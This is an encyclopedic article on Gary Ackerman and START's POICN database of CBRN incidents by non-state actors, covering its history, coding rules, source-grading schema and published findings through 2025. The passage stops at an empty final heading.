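# Gary Ackerman and the POICN database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents by non-state actors

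## Why the database was built and what Ackerman did, 2006 to 2017

Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) is a database of plots and attacks since 1990 in which non-state actors sought or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons for ideological reasons. A team under Gary Ackerman, who studies how terrorists choose their weapons, built it in the 2010s at a University of Maryland center called the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START). START now keeps an updated version online as the Violent Non-State Actor (VNSA) CBRN Event Database.

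CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Chemical agents harm by poisoning. Biological agents are microorganisms that cause disease, and researchers usually include toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. Radiological materials are radioactive but cannot sustain a chain reaction, while nuclear materials can be used to make a nuclear bomb. The older label for all of these, "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD), fits badly here because START judged that most recorded incidents did not involve a genuine weapon of that kind. *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a National Academies report by a committee that included Ackerman, calls CBRN terrorism extremely rare within non-state terrorism as a whole.

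A major reason for wanting a database is that these incidents are rare. The cases are spread over decades and dozens of countries, and people remember one or two of them far better than the rest, above all the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An event database puts every known case into one table. Each row is an event, which in POICN can be anything from an early plan to the use of an agent, and each column is a variable such as the date, the country or the perpetrator's ideology. The coders who fill in the table follow a codebook so that two of them would enter the same case in the same way. With a few hundred rows, a researcher can ask whether one type of group gets further than another, or whether the famous cases resemble the ordinary ones. A chronology also lists events, but mostly as short narrative entries, which are difficult to use for calculations.

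### What researchers had before 2010

According to START's *CBRN*, the introduction to its data portal, governments had worried about CBRN terrorism since the mid-1990s and had spent heavily on it, yet there was very little empirical analysis. People theorized from a few high-profile events or extrapolated from other kinds of terrorism. START's researchers found that existing data collections were either very narrow (for example, only biological incidents over a limited period) or chronologies with too few variables to be useful. Most compilers treated all sources as equally reliable, made little effort to check whether an event had happened, and had stopped updating their data. Binder and Ackerman (2019) make the same complaint about the scholarship in *Pick Your POICN*, the article that formally introduced the database, and attribute much of the problem to the lack of a comprehensive dataset.

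This is the builders' own case for the database, so it is worth checking against an older collection, the Monterey WMD Terrorism Database, which Ackerman later managed. Staff at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California, began it in 1997. Cameron, Pate and colleagues reported in 2000 that the staff started with 129 incidents from two existing works: a chronology that the RAND Corporation and the University of St Andrews had compiled for 1968 to 1995, and a 1995 study by Ron Purver of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. Both covered only chemical and biological cases. The Monterey staff added radiological and nuclear ones, went back to 1900, and had 687 incidents by February 2000. In 1999 alone they collected about 200,000 news articles to look for more.

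So the Monterey database was not narrow, and at that date it was not neglected, but some of START's other complaints do fit it. The staff sorted incidents by place, motive, type of group, agent, type of event and a few other categories, but Cameron and colleagues describe no category for the quality of the sources. The collection was also very inclusive. Of its 175 incidents for 1999, 99 were hoaxes, pranks or empty threats, most of them anthrax scares in the United States. Another 39 involved the actual use of an agent, which in 20 cases was tear gas. Slightly more than half of the year's incidents had a criminal motive and no ideological one.

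A single year accounted for a quarter of the CBRN incidents since 1900 in the Monterey database. Cameron and colleagues attributed this to the hoaxes and to the ease of searching news on the Internet. They had coded motive and type of event, so a user could have filtered the data to get a more sensible picture. But for security reasons the center gave only law enforcement agencies and certain other official bodies access to the full database, so most academics had only published summaries.

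The large general terrorism databases had a different weakness. START's Global Terrorism Database (GTD) leaves out plots that never reached an attack, which are much of what there is to study in the CBRN field. The general databases handled sources little better than the specialist ones did. In *Speaking Truth to Sources*, Ackerman and Pinson (2016) searched the codebooks of well-known datasets for a procedure they could borrow, and report being astonished at how little they found. RAND generally required two sources for each case in its worldwide incident database but did not explain how its staff judged them. The US National Counterterrorism Center warned users that its sources might vary in credibility but did not publish them. The GTD's managers graded their sources on a four-point scale but kept the grades for internal use. Outside terrorism research, two big collections of international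 events each relied on a single news outlet.

Ackerman and Pinson give two reasons why this matters more for CBRN than for, say, car bombs. Many of the reported incidents were controversial, and they knew from the start that officials would use the results to shape national security policy. One might add that a few invented cases make little difference among many thousands of ordinary attacks but a noticeable difference among a few hundred.

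Official records could not solve the problem. Ackerman and Pinson note that some governments lack the means to keep proper statistics, while others hide terrorism that embarrasses them or inflate it to justify a crackdown. Even honest governments define terrorism differently. The database therefore had to rely on open sources, meaning publicly available material such as news reports, court records and government reports, and it needed a way to record how far to trust each source. Ackerman and Pinson devised a grading scheme to do this, and it became the most distinctive part of POICN.

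### Ackerman's route to the project, and who else built it

Ackerman studied at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and then at Yale, and joined the Monterey Institute in September 2000. The Monterey database was already three years old, so he took it over rather than founding it, though his curriculum vitae lists it among the datasets he helped to create and expand. From 2004 to 2006 he directed the center's research program on WMD terrorism.

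He moved to START in June 2006 as research director, with more than 50 projects to coordinate. One of his tasks was to merge two large datasets into the combined GTD, which START released in June 2009. By the time work on POICN began, he had managed a CBRN collection with few variables and helped assemble a general one whose source grades outsiders could not see. The complaints in the later articles probably stem partly from this experience, although he and his co-authors present them as the result of a survey of codebooks.

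The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the part of the US Defense Department that deals with weapons of mass destruction, funded the project under grant HDTRA1-10-1-0017. *From Factors to Actors* (Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman, 2016) acknowledges the grant but omits a letter from its number. START's project page, *New Analytical Methods for the Exploitation of Open-Source Structured Databases*, lists Ronald Breiger, a sociologist at the University of Arizona, as leader, and Ackerman, Victor Asal, H. Brinton Milward and R. Karl Rethemeyer as his colleagues. Ackerman describes himself as co-principal investigator and head of data collection and management, and puts the grant at $340,000.

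Besides building a database, the team wanted to use the grant to learn which characteristics of terrorist groups are associated with a decision to pursue CBRN weapons, in the hope of finding early warning signs. Breiger was developing statistical methods for this, and these methods needed well-documented cases. POICN was the part of the project that supplied those cases, and it has outlasted the grant, which ended in April 2016.

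Ackerman ran START's Special Projects Division from September 2011 and was acting director of the whole consortium in the first half of 2013. He became director of its Unconventional Weapons and Technology Division in September 2014, when POICN had been under way for about four years. START credits that division with noticing the gap and filling it. The division did give the database a permanent home, but given these dates, the idea can hardly have begun there. Ackerman left Maryland in December 2017 and took up a post at the University at Albany, part of the State University of New York, the following month. The introductory article appeared more than a year later.

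Lauren Pinson was a senior researcher and project manager at START in the early years. She presented some of the first results and wrote the article on source grading with Ackerman. They also wrote *An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014), the first substantial study based on the data, which examined lone actors and small independent cells. By April 2016 she was a doctoral student at Yale. Markus Binder was a project manager and senior researcher by 2014. He is the first author of the introductory article, and *Chemical threats*, START's page of related projects, lists only him as POICN's investigator. Bylines can't prove who did what, but these suggest that Ackerman originated and directed the database, Pinson helped design the source grading, and Binder brought the database to publication and then maintained it.

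John Sawyer's role in the database is less clear. He, Ackerman and two others wrote a 2013 paper on methods for studying radicalization, but his name is not on the main articles about POICN or among the leaders of the DTRA project.

### The companion databases on perpetrators

Each row in POICN is an event, which makes the database poorly suited to some questions about people. A man who takes part in four plots is spread over four rows, and a plot by six people takes up one row, however different they are. START therefore built two more databases in which each row is a person: the Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries Database (CABNSAD) and its radiological and nuclear counterpart (RANNSAD). The two are now combined, and Binder (2025) explains in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* that the combined database is meant to help researchers understand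 individuals' motives and capabilities and how these relate to the pursuit and use of CBRN materials. Coders record details such as each person's education, previous experience with the materials and role in the plot.

CABNSAD came out of a separate study, which the DTRA funded through the Naval Postgraduate School. Ackerman led the study and puts its budget at $642,000, nearly twice his figure for the project behind POICN. The resulting report, *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014), uses profiles of individuals, statistical models of organizations and the judgments of an expert panel to try to identify which adversaries were most likely to turn to chemical or biological weapons. RANNSAD probably grew out of a similar study of radiological and nuclear adversaries that Ackerman finished for the Department of Homeland Security in March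 2010.

The perpetrator databases deliberately differ from POICN by including criminals as well as ideologues. This makes sense for studying what a person with a given training can do, since a poisoner's skills don't depend on his politics. But newspapers and court reports seldom mention a suspect's schooling, and Binder gives the level of education as unknown for 393 of the 541 people in the combined database. Any estimate from it of how much expertise an attack requires therefore relies on the minority whose backgrounds were made public.

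### From first coding to publication

The first complete pass over the data covered 1990 to 2010 and identified 449 incidents. Ackerman and Pinson used these to test their grading scheme. Pinson then presented findings from 458 cases from 1990 to 2011 in a talk that START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* summarizes.

Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci first showed POICN to a wider public in August 2014, in *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN*, published on the national-security website War on the Rocks. The article included three graphics: a map of events by type of agent, a count by country and a breakdown by ideology. It described POICN as a dataset that had been in development for four years and was not yet available to the public. That puts the start in 2010, which matches the fiscal year in the grant number ("10"). Binder later estimated that gathering the data initially took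 about five years, followed by several more of upkeep, so the main collection should have been finished around 2015.

Breiger and colleagues reported 534 cases for 1990 to 2015 in their April 2016 article. The article introducing POICN went online in March 2019, but some people cite it as Binder and Ackerman (2021) because the journal did not print it until 2021. Analyses based on POICN were therefore in circulation before its makers had published a full description of it.

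The article gives a total of 517 events for 1990 to 2017, fewer than in 2016 despite covering two more years. Unless the two figures count different things, the coders must have removed or merged at least 17 cases, and more if they added any. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, the project's own page, gives the same total but ends the period in 2016. At that stage researchers had to write to the project team to request the data.

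## How an incident is selected, classified and graded

### What counts as an event

START's coders add a case to the VNSA CBRN Event Database only if it meets three criteria. It must be intentional, meaning that someone consciously decided to do it. It must involve actual, planned or threatened violence against people or property. The perpetrators must act independently of any state. A group that gets materials or training from a government still qualifies, as long as the government doesn't control its planning or operations.

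The motive must also be ideological. In their War on the Rocks article, Ackerman and colleagues ruled out criminal, personal and idiosyncratic motives, so the database excludes the poisoning of a relative for an inheritance, whatever the agent.

Motive is probably the hardest of these requirements to apply, because perpetrators often aren't caught and don't always explain themselves. In his 2025 report, Binder says START keeps some possibly criminal events if the target or the circumstances suggest an ideological element. The database includes 43 such events, labeled "criminal". START left out four of five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012 because they were unambiguously criminal. But Binder concedes that START included some other events because they are prominent and might have had an ideological element, and that these would arguably fit better elsewhere.

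The ideology is unknown for another 60 events. Adding the 43 "criminal" events brings the total with no identified ideology to 103 of 593, or about one in six, although the database is supposed to contain only ideological events. The setting of an attack can point to a political motive even when nobody knows whose it was, which partly explains why such events are included. A researcher who wants only clear cases of terrorism should look at these 103 before using the totals.

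POICN excludes hoaxes and empty threats, which the Monterey database included. It includes a threat only if the person making it has the agent.

START limits itself strictly to open sources. Binder says the team used no restricted government material or unpublished reports and did not interview the people who investigated the events.

### How coders count and classify events

START counts each occurrence as a separate event, even if the same people are behind several of them. Binder reports 22 events by a single group in China in 1998. START's sister database of criminal events, which uses the same basic coding scheme, has five events for a Hawaiian criminal group that released a chemical in nightclubs five times. A long campaign can therefore fill many more rows than a single attack that kills a dozen people. The rows also aren't fully independent for statistical purposes, because one group's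 decision can produce twenty of them.

A single event can also involve several agents. In 51 events the perpetrators explored both chemical and biological ones. Such an event counts under each type, so the shares for the different types add up to more than 100 percent. Coders enter the agent that the perpetrators intended to use, even if they ended up with another. Toxins have their own flag because experts disagree about whether they are chemical or biological weapons. Coders then mark each toxin event as primarily one or the other.

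The most important classification is how far an event got. Ackerman and Pinson use seven event types in ascending order, from a plot to the use of an agent, and START also mentions "proto-plots" on its project page. A proto-plot is presumably an early discussion that has not yet become a plan, since Ackerman and colleagues include even groups that only talked about seeking or using an agent. For publication, START has merged the types into broader groups, though not always in the same way.

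| Event type | Group by the 2014 definitions | Group by the 2025 definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Protoplot | Plot or pursuit | Non-attack |
| Plot | Plot or pursuit | Non-attack |
| Attempted acquisition | Plot or pursuit | Non-attack |
| Possession of an agent | Possession | Non-attack |
| Possession of a weapon | Possession | Non-attack |
| Threat with possession | Possession | Non-attack |
| Attempted use | Possession, if one reads the definition literally | Attack |
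| Use of an agent | Attack | Attack |

In 2014 an "attack" was an event in which someone used an agent, and "possession" covered any acquisition that did not lead to use. By 2025 Binder was also counting attempted use as an attack. Anyone comparing attack counts from different releases needs to know which definition each one uses.

The scale measures how far an incident progressed, not how serious it was. The use of an agent ranks at the top even if nobody is hurt, while a plot to kill thousands may rank near the bottom if police arrest the group during planning. Casualties are recorded in separate variables.

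### How coders score a source

All of these classifications depend on somebody's account of what happened. Ackerman and Pinson designed their Source Evaluation Schema to assess how confident one can be that an event occurred as described. They distinguish the validity of data, meaning how closely the data match what happened, from the credibility of a source, meaning how likely it is that another observer, fully competent and with no stake in the matter, would have reported the same thing. Researchers who work from open sources can't observe validity directly, so the schema uses the credibility of the sources to estimate it.

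Coders first score each source, usually a news story, for objectivity and competence, based on the text itself and the reputation of its author and publisher. A serious fault in either the author or the publisher is enough to lower the score.

| Score | Objectivity | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low: consistent bias, or a text that is clearly not objective | Low: serious and widespread doubts about the reporting, a lack of skills or resources, or substantive errors in the text |
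| 1 | Potential: a record of bias in some cases but not in others | Questionable: a sound text from a source without a good reputation, or a flawed text from a source with one |
| 2 | High: no reputation for systematic bias and no sign of it in the text | General: a good reputation and a sound text, but no regular coverage of the subject or region |
| 3 | (not used) | Full: proven competence in both the subject and the region |

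It is hard to know the reputation of every provincial newspaper, so coders could ask regional experts and researchers on other datasets. If that didn't help, they looked into the publication's record themselves. The team kept a list of publications with provisional scores and revised it as the same publications came up again. This must have made the scoring more consistent, though one misjudged newspaper could also affect many events.

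### How the scores become a grade

The main result is the event's source-derived validity, a grade from 1 to 3. Coders first discard any source with a score of 0 on either scale, because Ackerman and Pinson hold that a predominantly biased or incompetent source corroborates nothing. Then they count the independent sources that remain:

- **1:** a single source, or several that are not independent of one another
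- **2:** two independent sources that agree on the broad nature of the event
- **3:** three or more independent sources that agree, or two that agree despite having opposite biases

Separate codes cover events for which coders found no usable source, or knew of one but could not get or translate it.

Two sources are independent if they have different original authors and don't draw on the same underlying material. Several stories from the same institution count as one source. Two outlets with the same bias also count as one, since people who share a cause may have the same reasons to mislead. The team could not always apply these rules, because international news organizations often use local freelancers without naming them, and one freelancer may have written similar stories for several outlets.

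Suppose coders find four reports of a foiled plot. The first is by a news agency with an experienced correspondent in the region, and they give it 2 for objectivity and 3 for competence. The second is a foreign newspaper's reprint of the agency's story, so they mark it as "inherited" and don't count it. The third, in a tabloid, adds lurid details, but the tabloid has no reputation for serious journalism, so they give it 0 for competence and discard it. The fourth is a state-run outlet's own report. The outlet is competent but sometimes favors the government, so it gets 1 for objectivity, which is enough for it to count. That leaves two independent sources, and the event gets a grade of 2.

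If a second state-run outlet with the same bias confirmed the plot, the grade would still be 2. If the agency had never covered the story, but coders had found a report in an opposition newspaper with the opposite bias to the state-run outlet's, the event would get a 3. Ackerman and Pinson reason that an event is more credible when sources with opposite biases agree on it. That seems right, but it has the odd consequence that replacing an impartial source with a partisan one can raise the grade, while two excellent impartial sources get only a 2.

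The grade also takes little account of a source's quality once it meets the minimum standard. A thorough but uncorroborated court judgment gets a 1, the same as a single story from a newspaper of questionable competence. A low grade therefore means that there is little corroboration, not that the event probably didn't happen. If the 22 Chinese events of 1998 all rest on the government's own announcement, for example, each should have a 1. Conversely, events in countries with many news outlets may be more likely to reach a 3.

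Even when good sources agree with one another, it can be unclear whether an event belongs in the database. Ackerman and Pinson mention a case in which everyone agreed that dozens of people had died of a disease, but nobody could tell whether it was a natural outbreak or an attack. The database records this kind of doubt in a separate measure, event uncertainty. A 0 means that all sources agree that the event qualifies, and a 1 means that most observers think so but there is some doubt. A 2 means that the event was most likely an accident or had natural causes, although at least one observer has suggested otherwise. The database therefore deliberately includes some events that probably weren't attacks or plots, and users who don't want them have to filter them out.

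The last part of the schema concerns details such as the date, the city or the type of event. In the early version, 84 of the 139 core variables have two flags each. One flag marks details given by only one reasonably credible source, and the other marks details on which such sources disagree. A source is reasonably credible if it scores at least 1 for objectivity and at least 2 for competence. This is stricter than the rule for the overall grade, so a source of questionable competence can help to establish that an event happened but can't confirm its details.

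When sources conflict, coders normally use the most recent reasonably credible one, because later reports tend to be better on matters such as death tolls and who was responsible. If all the sources date from the same period, coders go with the majority, or with the higher-scoring source if there are only two.

### The trial on 449 events

Ackerman and Pinson report 3,290 sources for the 449 events in the trial, or about seven per event. They thank John Sawyer for helping to create POICN and implement the schema.

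Coders rated 1,253 of the sources high for objectivity and gave 1,223 full marks for competence. They gave 38 sources a 0 for objectivity and two a 0 for competence, so the rule about discarding bad sources removed at most 40. Another 781 took their information from another source, and the team had not obtained about 600 others. So in practice the schema mainly kept coders from counting the same story twice. Ackerman and Pinson expected the competence score to matter more once the team began to use blogs and social media.

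Of the 449 events, 223 (almost exactly half) had the top grade. For 152 events, about a third, the event type depended on a single reasonably credible source. This matters because the event type determines whether something counts as an attack or as a plot that was never carried out. Sources disagreed about the type in only 19 cases, but this is limited reassurance, since a disagreement requires at least two credible sources that cover the point.

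To test whether different people would apply the schema consistently, Ackerman and Pinson gave ten cases to seven new coders during their training. In nine of the ten, at least six of the seven agreed on the source-derived validity. This is a good result for beginners, though the test was tiny and some agreement would occur by chance on such a short scale. Ackerman and Pinson report no comparable figure for the event types, or for objectivity and competence, which they consider more subjective. Grading the sources added about 10 percent to the time a trained coder needed for a case.

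### What changes when weak cases drop out

The grades matter to the results. The arrest rate, the share of events in which the authorities arrested at least one perpetrator, differs by 13 percentage points between the full set of events and those with the top grade. Some differences within regions are larger. In Russia and Eastern Europe, including events with lower grades more than doubles the number of events in which someone possessed a weapon.

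Ackerman and Pinson also ran an ordinal regression, a statistical model for outcomes that have an order but no natural unit, like the event types. It estimates how region and perpetrator type affect the odds that an event gets further up the scale. With all 449 events, the coefficient for the Middle East and North Africa was 0.81, which means that events there had about 2.2 times the odds of comparable North American events of reaching a higher level. With only the 223 top-graded events, the coefficient was 2.14, or about 8.5 times the odds.

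Both estimates are imprecise, and the smaller sample has very little data in places. For South and Central America, the top-graded events vary too little for the model to give a meaningful estimate. A third model provides better evidence because it uses 436 events together and lets the effect of the Middle East and North Africa depend on the grade. Among lower-graded events, the region is practically indistinguishable from North America, with a coefficient of 0.05. Among top-graded events, the coefficient is 2.13 higher, a highly significant difference.

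The article's text doesn't quite match its table of results. The text says Asia was the only region with a significant effect in the full data, but the table gives the Middle East and North Africa a p-value of 0.026, which is significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the table is right, the effect for the Middle East and North Africa was already significant before the weak cases were removed, though removing them changed its size a lot. The text also says that cults stop being significant among the top-graded events, while the table gives them a p-value of 0.008.

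It is also unclear which estimate is closer to the truth. Ackerman and Pinson suggest that most reporting errors in this field come from sensationalism, which puts false cases into the data. If so, the top-graded events give the better picture. But an attack may attract more reporters than a plot, especially where police say little about their arrests. Keeping only the well-documented events would then remove many genuine plots and make the region look more prone to attacks than it is. Across the whole dataset, grade and event type are only very weakly associated, which counts against this as a general explanation, though it could still be true of one region.

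Ackerman and Pinson present the models as illustrations and warn against basing policy on them. Their main argument doesn't depend on which model is right. If a database has no grades, or its managers keep them private, a user can run only one of these analyses and won't learn that another selection of cases gives a different answer.

That benefit depends on people using the grades. Binder does not break down his 2025 totals by source-derived validity. START's public search tool, the *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, shows only some of the variables, so anyone who wants to repeat the comparison on the current version would probably need to request the full data.

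Ackerman and Pinson acknowledge that the schema can help with false cases but not with genuine ones that are missing, and that unreported events call for different remedies. Underreporting is a particular problem in countries without an independent press. Restricting the data to the top grade can add to the missing cases, because real events with little coverage drop out along with the invented ones. While updating the database for its online version, the START team searched again, as far back as January 2000, for events that earlier coders had missed or that had become public only later.

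## What successive releases show about frequency and success, 2014 to 2025

START has published totals from the database several times since 2014, and some of the apparent changes between them come from new definitions. In a 2014 preview of the data, Ackerman and colleagues gave figures in the text only for the United States, which had 88 events from 1990 to 2013: 47 attacks, 6 cases of possession, and 35 plots or failed attempts to acquire an agent. In 2019, Binder and Ackerman reported 517 events worldwide. *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023), a study of why insurgents turn to CBRN weapons, reports that an agent was used in 224 of them.

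Ackerman had left by the time START relaunched POICN as the VNSA CBRN Event Database. Steve Sin, the new director of the Unconventional Weapons and Technology Division, led the project, with Binder as technical lead. In START's *Unconventional Weapons and Technology division announces upcoming CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2022), Sin said the funding would let the team keep the data current and change what it collected, which they had long wanted to do. START planned to open the portal in December 2022 and until then gave the data only to government users. At launch, the database covered events through May 2022, according to START's *Unconventional Weapons and Technology division launches CBRN Data Suite and Portal*. In January 2025, Binder published the fullest set of figures so far.

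| Release | Period | Events | Attacks | What counts as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 preview, United States only | 1990–2013 | 88 | 47 | Use of an agent |
| 2019 article | 1990–2017 | 517 | 224 | Use of an agent |
| January 2025 report | 1990–June 2024 | 593 | 284 | Use or attempted use |

The total grew by 76 events between 2019 and 2025. START recorded no more than 10 events in any year after 2017, so those years can account for at most 70 of the additional events. At least six must come from years the 2019 article already covered, which suggests that the renewed search for missed cases found some.

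American events rose from 88 to 125, but attacks rose only from 47 to 49, even though the later count includes failed attempts at use. Plots and other non-attacks rose from 41 to 76, so the share of American events that were attacks fell from 53 to 39 percent. Some of the added plots must be new, and START may have found others in older records. Both kinds lower the share, so it depends on how many plots come to light as well as on how capable the plotters are.

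### The database in 2026

START does not seem to have released newer data. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite* (Binder, 2025), a research brief from April 2025, repeats the total of 593. As of March 2026, START's list of its work on the subject, *Chemical and Biological Threats*, included no later data release. In January 2026, START still gave December 31, 2024 as the date of the event database's last update, and its *Criminal CBRN Event Database (Beta) Search* showed the same date in June.

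The portal was still online in August 2026. On the home page of START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*, the team promises regular updates and names a Defense Department research office as sponsor, but doesn't say whether the office is still paying. START lost a lot of other federal money in 2025. In *Letter from the Director*, written that spring, acting director Amy Pate said the terminated grants made up about 40 percent of START's annual budget and that it might have to charge for data. She did not mention the CBRN databases. START has kept operating, and the team may be collecting events that it hasn't released, but it is safest to assume that the public version stops in mid-2024.

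### How often events occur

The 593 events average about 17 a year, and the 284 attacks about 8. CBRN incidents are a tiny part of terrorism. Asal and colleagues count 433 of them among the 181,691 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2017, or about one in 420.

The yearly averages are poor guides to any particular year. According to Binder, events increased rapidly in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000, except in 2005 and from 2014 to 2017. No year after 2017 had more than 10 events, so a forecast of 17, the average, would have been too high in each of those years.

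Attacks are even more clustered in time than events, because a few groups account for most of the peaks. Aum Shinrikyo caused the first peak, in Japan in the early 1990s. Al-Qaeda in Iraq caused another in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, caused the one from 2014 to 2017. A smaller peak came in 2010, when nine of the 12 attacks took place in Afghanistan.

The 1998 peak comes from the single Chinese group with 22 events. Chinese authorities reported only two other events in the 35 years. The database lists 23 of China's 24 events as attacks, so at least 21 of the group's 22 must be attacks, or about 7 percent of the world total.

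At least 122 attacks, or 43 percent, took place in the immediate setting of active insurgencies in Afghanistan, Cambodia, Colombia, Iraq, Russia, Sri Lanka, Syria, Türkiye and Ukraine. Without them, the world average falls below five attacks a year. Binder criticizes researchers for lumping insurgents together with terrorists for decades. The distinction matters because an insurgent group may have more resources and a stable base, and may want a chemical weapon to use against soldiers. He found very little sign of serious biological, radiological or nuclear work by insurgents.

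He also expects government forces to encounter CBRN agents more often in irregular wars as industrial materials and skills spread. He says insurgents' chemical attacks have become more sophisticated, but the published totals can't confirm this because they measure only the number of incidents. They show that attacks since 2021 have been confined to Ukraine and Russia, where it must be difficult to apply the rule that perpetrators act independently of any state.

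Non-attacks have followed a different course, rising fairly steadily until 2005, dropping sharply, and recovering between 2008 and 2012. They rose again from 2015 to 2020, when Islamic State was expanding its operations abroad and START recorded 36 abandoned or foiled plots. This increase began a year or two after the increase in Islamic State's attacks, and the decline also came later. Binder thinks the changes in non-attacks reflect stronger law enforcement. If so, a rise in recorded plots may mean there are more plotters or the police are looking harder.

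The long decline in events is probably real, because news became much easier to search after 2000, which should have pushed the counts up. The Monterey staff believed that easier searching had raised their own count in 1999. Counts for the last couple of years are less certain, since cases often become public only after a delay. But the delay can hardly explain low numbers as far back as 2018, and the defeat of Islamic State in Iraq and Syria is an obvious reason for attacks to have fallen around then.

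### Which weapons reach an attack

Most events involve chemicals, and an even larger share of attacks do. The event counts below are approximate because they come from Binder's percentages.

| Weapon type | Events | Attacks, including attempts | Share reaching an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 456 (76.9%) | 237 (83.5%) | 52% |
| Biological, including toxins | 132 (22.3%) | 28 (9.9%) | 21% |
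| Radiological | 57 (9.6%) | 5 or 10 | 9% or 18% |
| Nuclear | 18 (3%) | none reported | – |

The radiological figure is uncertain because Binder puts radiological attacks at 1.7 percent "of all events" in a passage that covers only attacks. The last radiological attack was in 2009.

Biological plots reach an attack much less often than chemical ones. Part of the gap could come from the 51 events in which perpetrators explored both kinds of weapon, because a group that then used a chemical adds to the biological total without adding a biological attack. Even with all 51 removed from that total, only about 35 percent of the remaining biological events reached an attack.

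Slightly more than half of the biological events involve toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. The database records no attack or attempted attack with any other biological agent since 2011. Binder concludes that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and limited to criminals with inside access. He mentions Aum Shinrikyo's biological program elsewhere in the same report, so he presumably doesn't regard it as sophisticated.

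### What counts as success

Of the 593 events, 284, or 48 percent, reached an attack, which is the most generous measure of success. Binder uses this measure in the "success" column of his table of ideologies, but it includes failed attempts to use an agent. START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*, a summary of a talk Binder gave in October 2024, has the same problem when it contrasts 308 failed or abandoned plots with 283 "successful attacks". The best available figure for actual use is the older one of 224 out of 517, or 43 percent.

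The breakdown by ideology shows that this measure is a poor guide to skill. The rate is 9 percent for right-wing perpetrators (2 of 22), 35 percent for Islamists (70 of 199), 61 percent for cults (27 of 44) and 100 percent for anti-abortion extremists (22 of 22). Some anti-abortion extremists probably planned such attacks and gave up without anyone hearing about it. The rate is 75 percent where the ideology is unknown, because an attack leaves victims and evidence even if nobody finds the culprit, whereas a plot usually becomes known when the police find the plotters.

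People seem to have been injured in 159 of the 284 attacks, or 56 percent. Binder reports deaths from the CBRN agent in only 65 attacks and gives this as 31.3 percent, but 65 out of 284 is 22.9 percent. Another 28 attacks had too little information to determine the number of deaths. If all 28 were fatal and none is already among the 65, the share would be about a third.

Over 35 years, the attacks killed 546 people and injured at least 5,845. They killed fewer than two people each on average, but Binder doesn't show how much of the total came from a few large attacks. He says the true numbers are probably higher, and medical researchers who used the database in 2023 arrived at higher ones.

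### Plots that the perpetrators gave up

START knows of 32 plots that the perpetrators abandoned, about one in ten non-attacks. In 12 of these cases, they went on to a conventional plot. A British couple, for example, planned a poisoning in 2016 and then switched to planning a bombing. An Islamic State cell in Sydney gave up a chemical plot in 2017, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to a chemical plot, which the authorities stopped.

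Binder sensibly concludes that plotters who give up on CBRN weapons don't necessarily give up on terrorism. He adds that a government might do better not to push plotters toward conventional weapons if their CBRN plot is more likely to fail or be discovered than a conventional one.

The proportion, 12 out of 32, is harder to interpret. Plotters who lose interest rarely attract attention, while those who move on to a bomb may be arrested for it, and investigators then discover the earlier plan. This would make the switch to conventional weapons look more common than it is. But the 12 are only the confirmed cases, and Binder suspects that some people who carried out conventional attacks had earlier considered CBRN weapons without anyone finding out.

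### Missing plots and the importance of open courts

If START could add every undiscovered plot, the share of events reaching an attack would fall below 48 percent, probably by a lot. In his October 2024 talk, Binder said that a high proportion of known plots came to light through chance encounters with the police, and relatively few through informants, undercover agents or stings. If discovery depends so much on luck, many other plots have probably escaped notice. But he also warned that public accounts understate the role of surveillance, and that surveillance tip-offs probably led to many of the searches recorded as ordinary police work.

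The differences between countries fit this explanation:

| Country | Events | Attacks | Share reaching an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 24 | 23 | 96% |
| Cambodia | 19 | 16 | 84% |
| Iraq | 52 | 42 | 81% |
| Afghanistan | 25 | 19 | 76% |
| Japan | 40 | 27 | 68% |
| United States | 125 | 49 | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 9 at most | 29% at most |
| Russia | 50 | 13 | 26% |

An abandoned plan was unlikely to appear in a newspaper or court record in Iraq or Cambodia, whereas prosecutors in Britain and the United States announce such cases. Part of the difference between these countries may still be real, since insurgents who control territory can prepare an attack with less interference. Russia differs from the other countries with insurgencies in having many non-attacks. Some of these may be weakly supported, as many of the region's weapon-possession cases were in Ackerman and Pinson's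 trial.

Open courts probably inflate the American share as well. The United States accounts for 17 percent of attacks and 25 percent of non-attacks in the event database, 35 percent of people in the perpetrator database, and 62 percent of events in the criminal database. Its share is higher where the data depend more on arrests and trials. Binder attributes the perpetrator and criminal figures mainly to the openness of the American justice system and considers language barriers a minor problem.

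The same bias can change which ideologies seem important. Ethnonationalists account for 126 events in one database but only 18 identified people in the other, while right-wing extremists account for 22 events and 56 people. The databases cover different periods, and a right-wing plot may have several defendants, which could explain some of the difference. But most ethnonationalist perpetrators also belong to organized groups, whose members may never be named in court.

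Binder says backgrounds are missing from the perpetrator database partly because officials aren't interested in giving out biographical details. Outlets that do pursue these details tend to be less reliable. Interviews with prisoners would help, but he says they would be expensive, raise ethical problems and go beyond the scope of the project. In his talk, he asked law enforcement officials to make themselves available to researchers.

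These gaps weaken his conclusion that perpetrators generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Of the 148 people whose education is known, 105 had attended university, and 54 of those had gone on to postgraduate study. Medicine was the most common field. Reporters may be more likely to mention a suspect's education when he is a doctor, which would exaggerate these numbers. A medical degree also doesn't make someone a weapons expert. Still, the known cases can't establish that the others were unskilled.

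### The serious cases that the ideological rule leaves out

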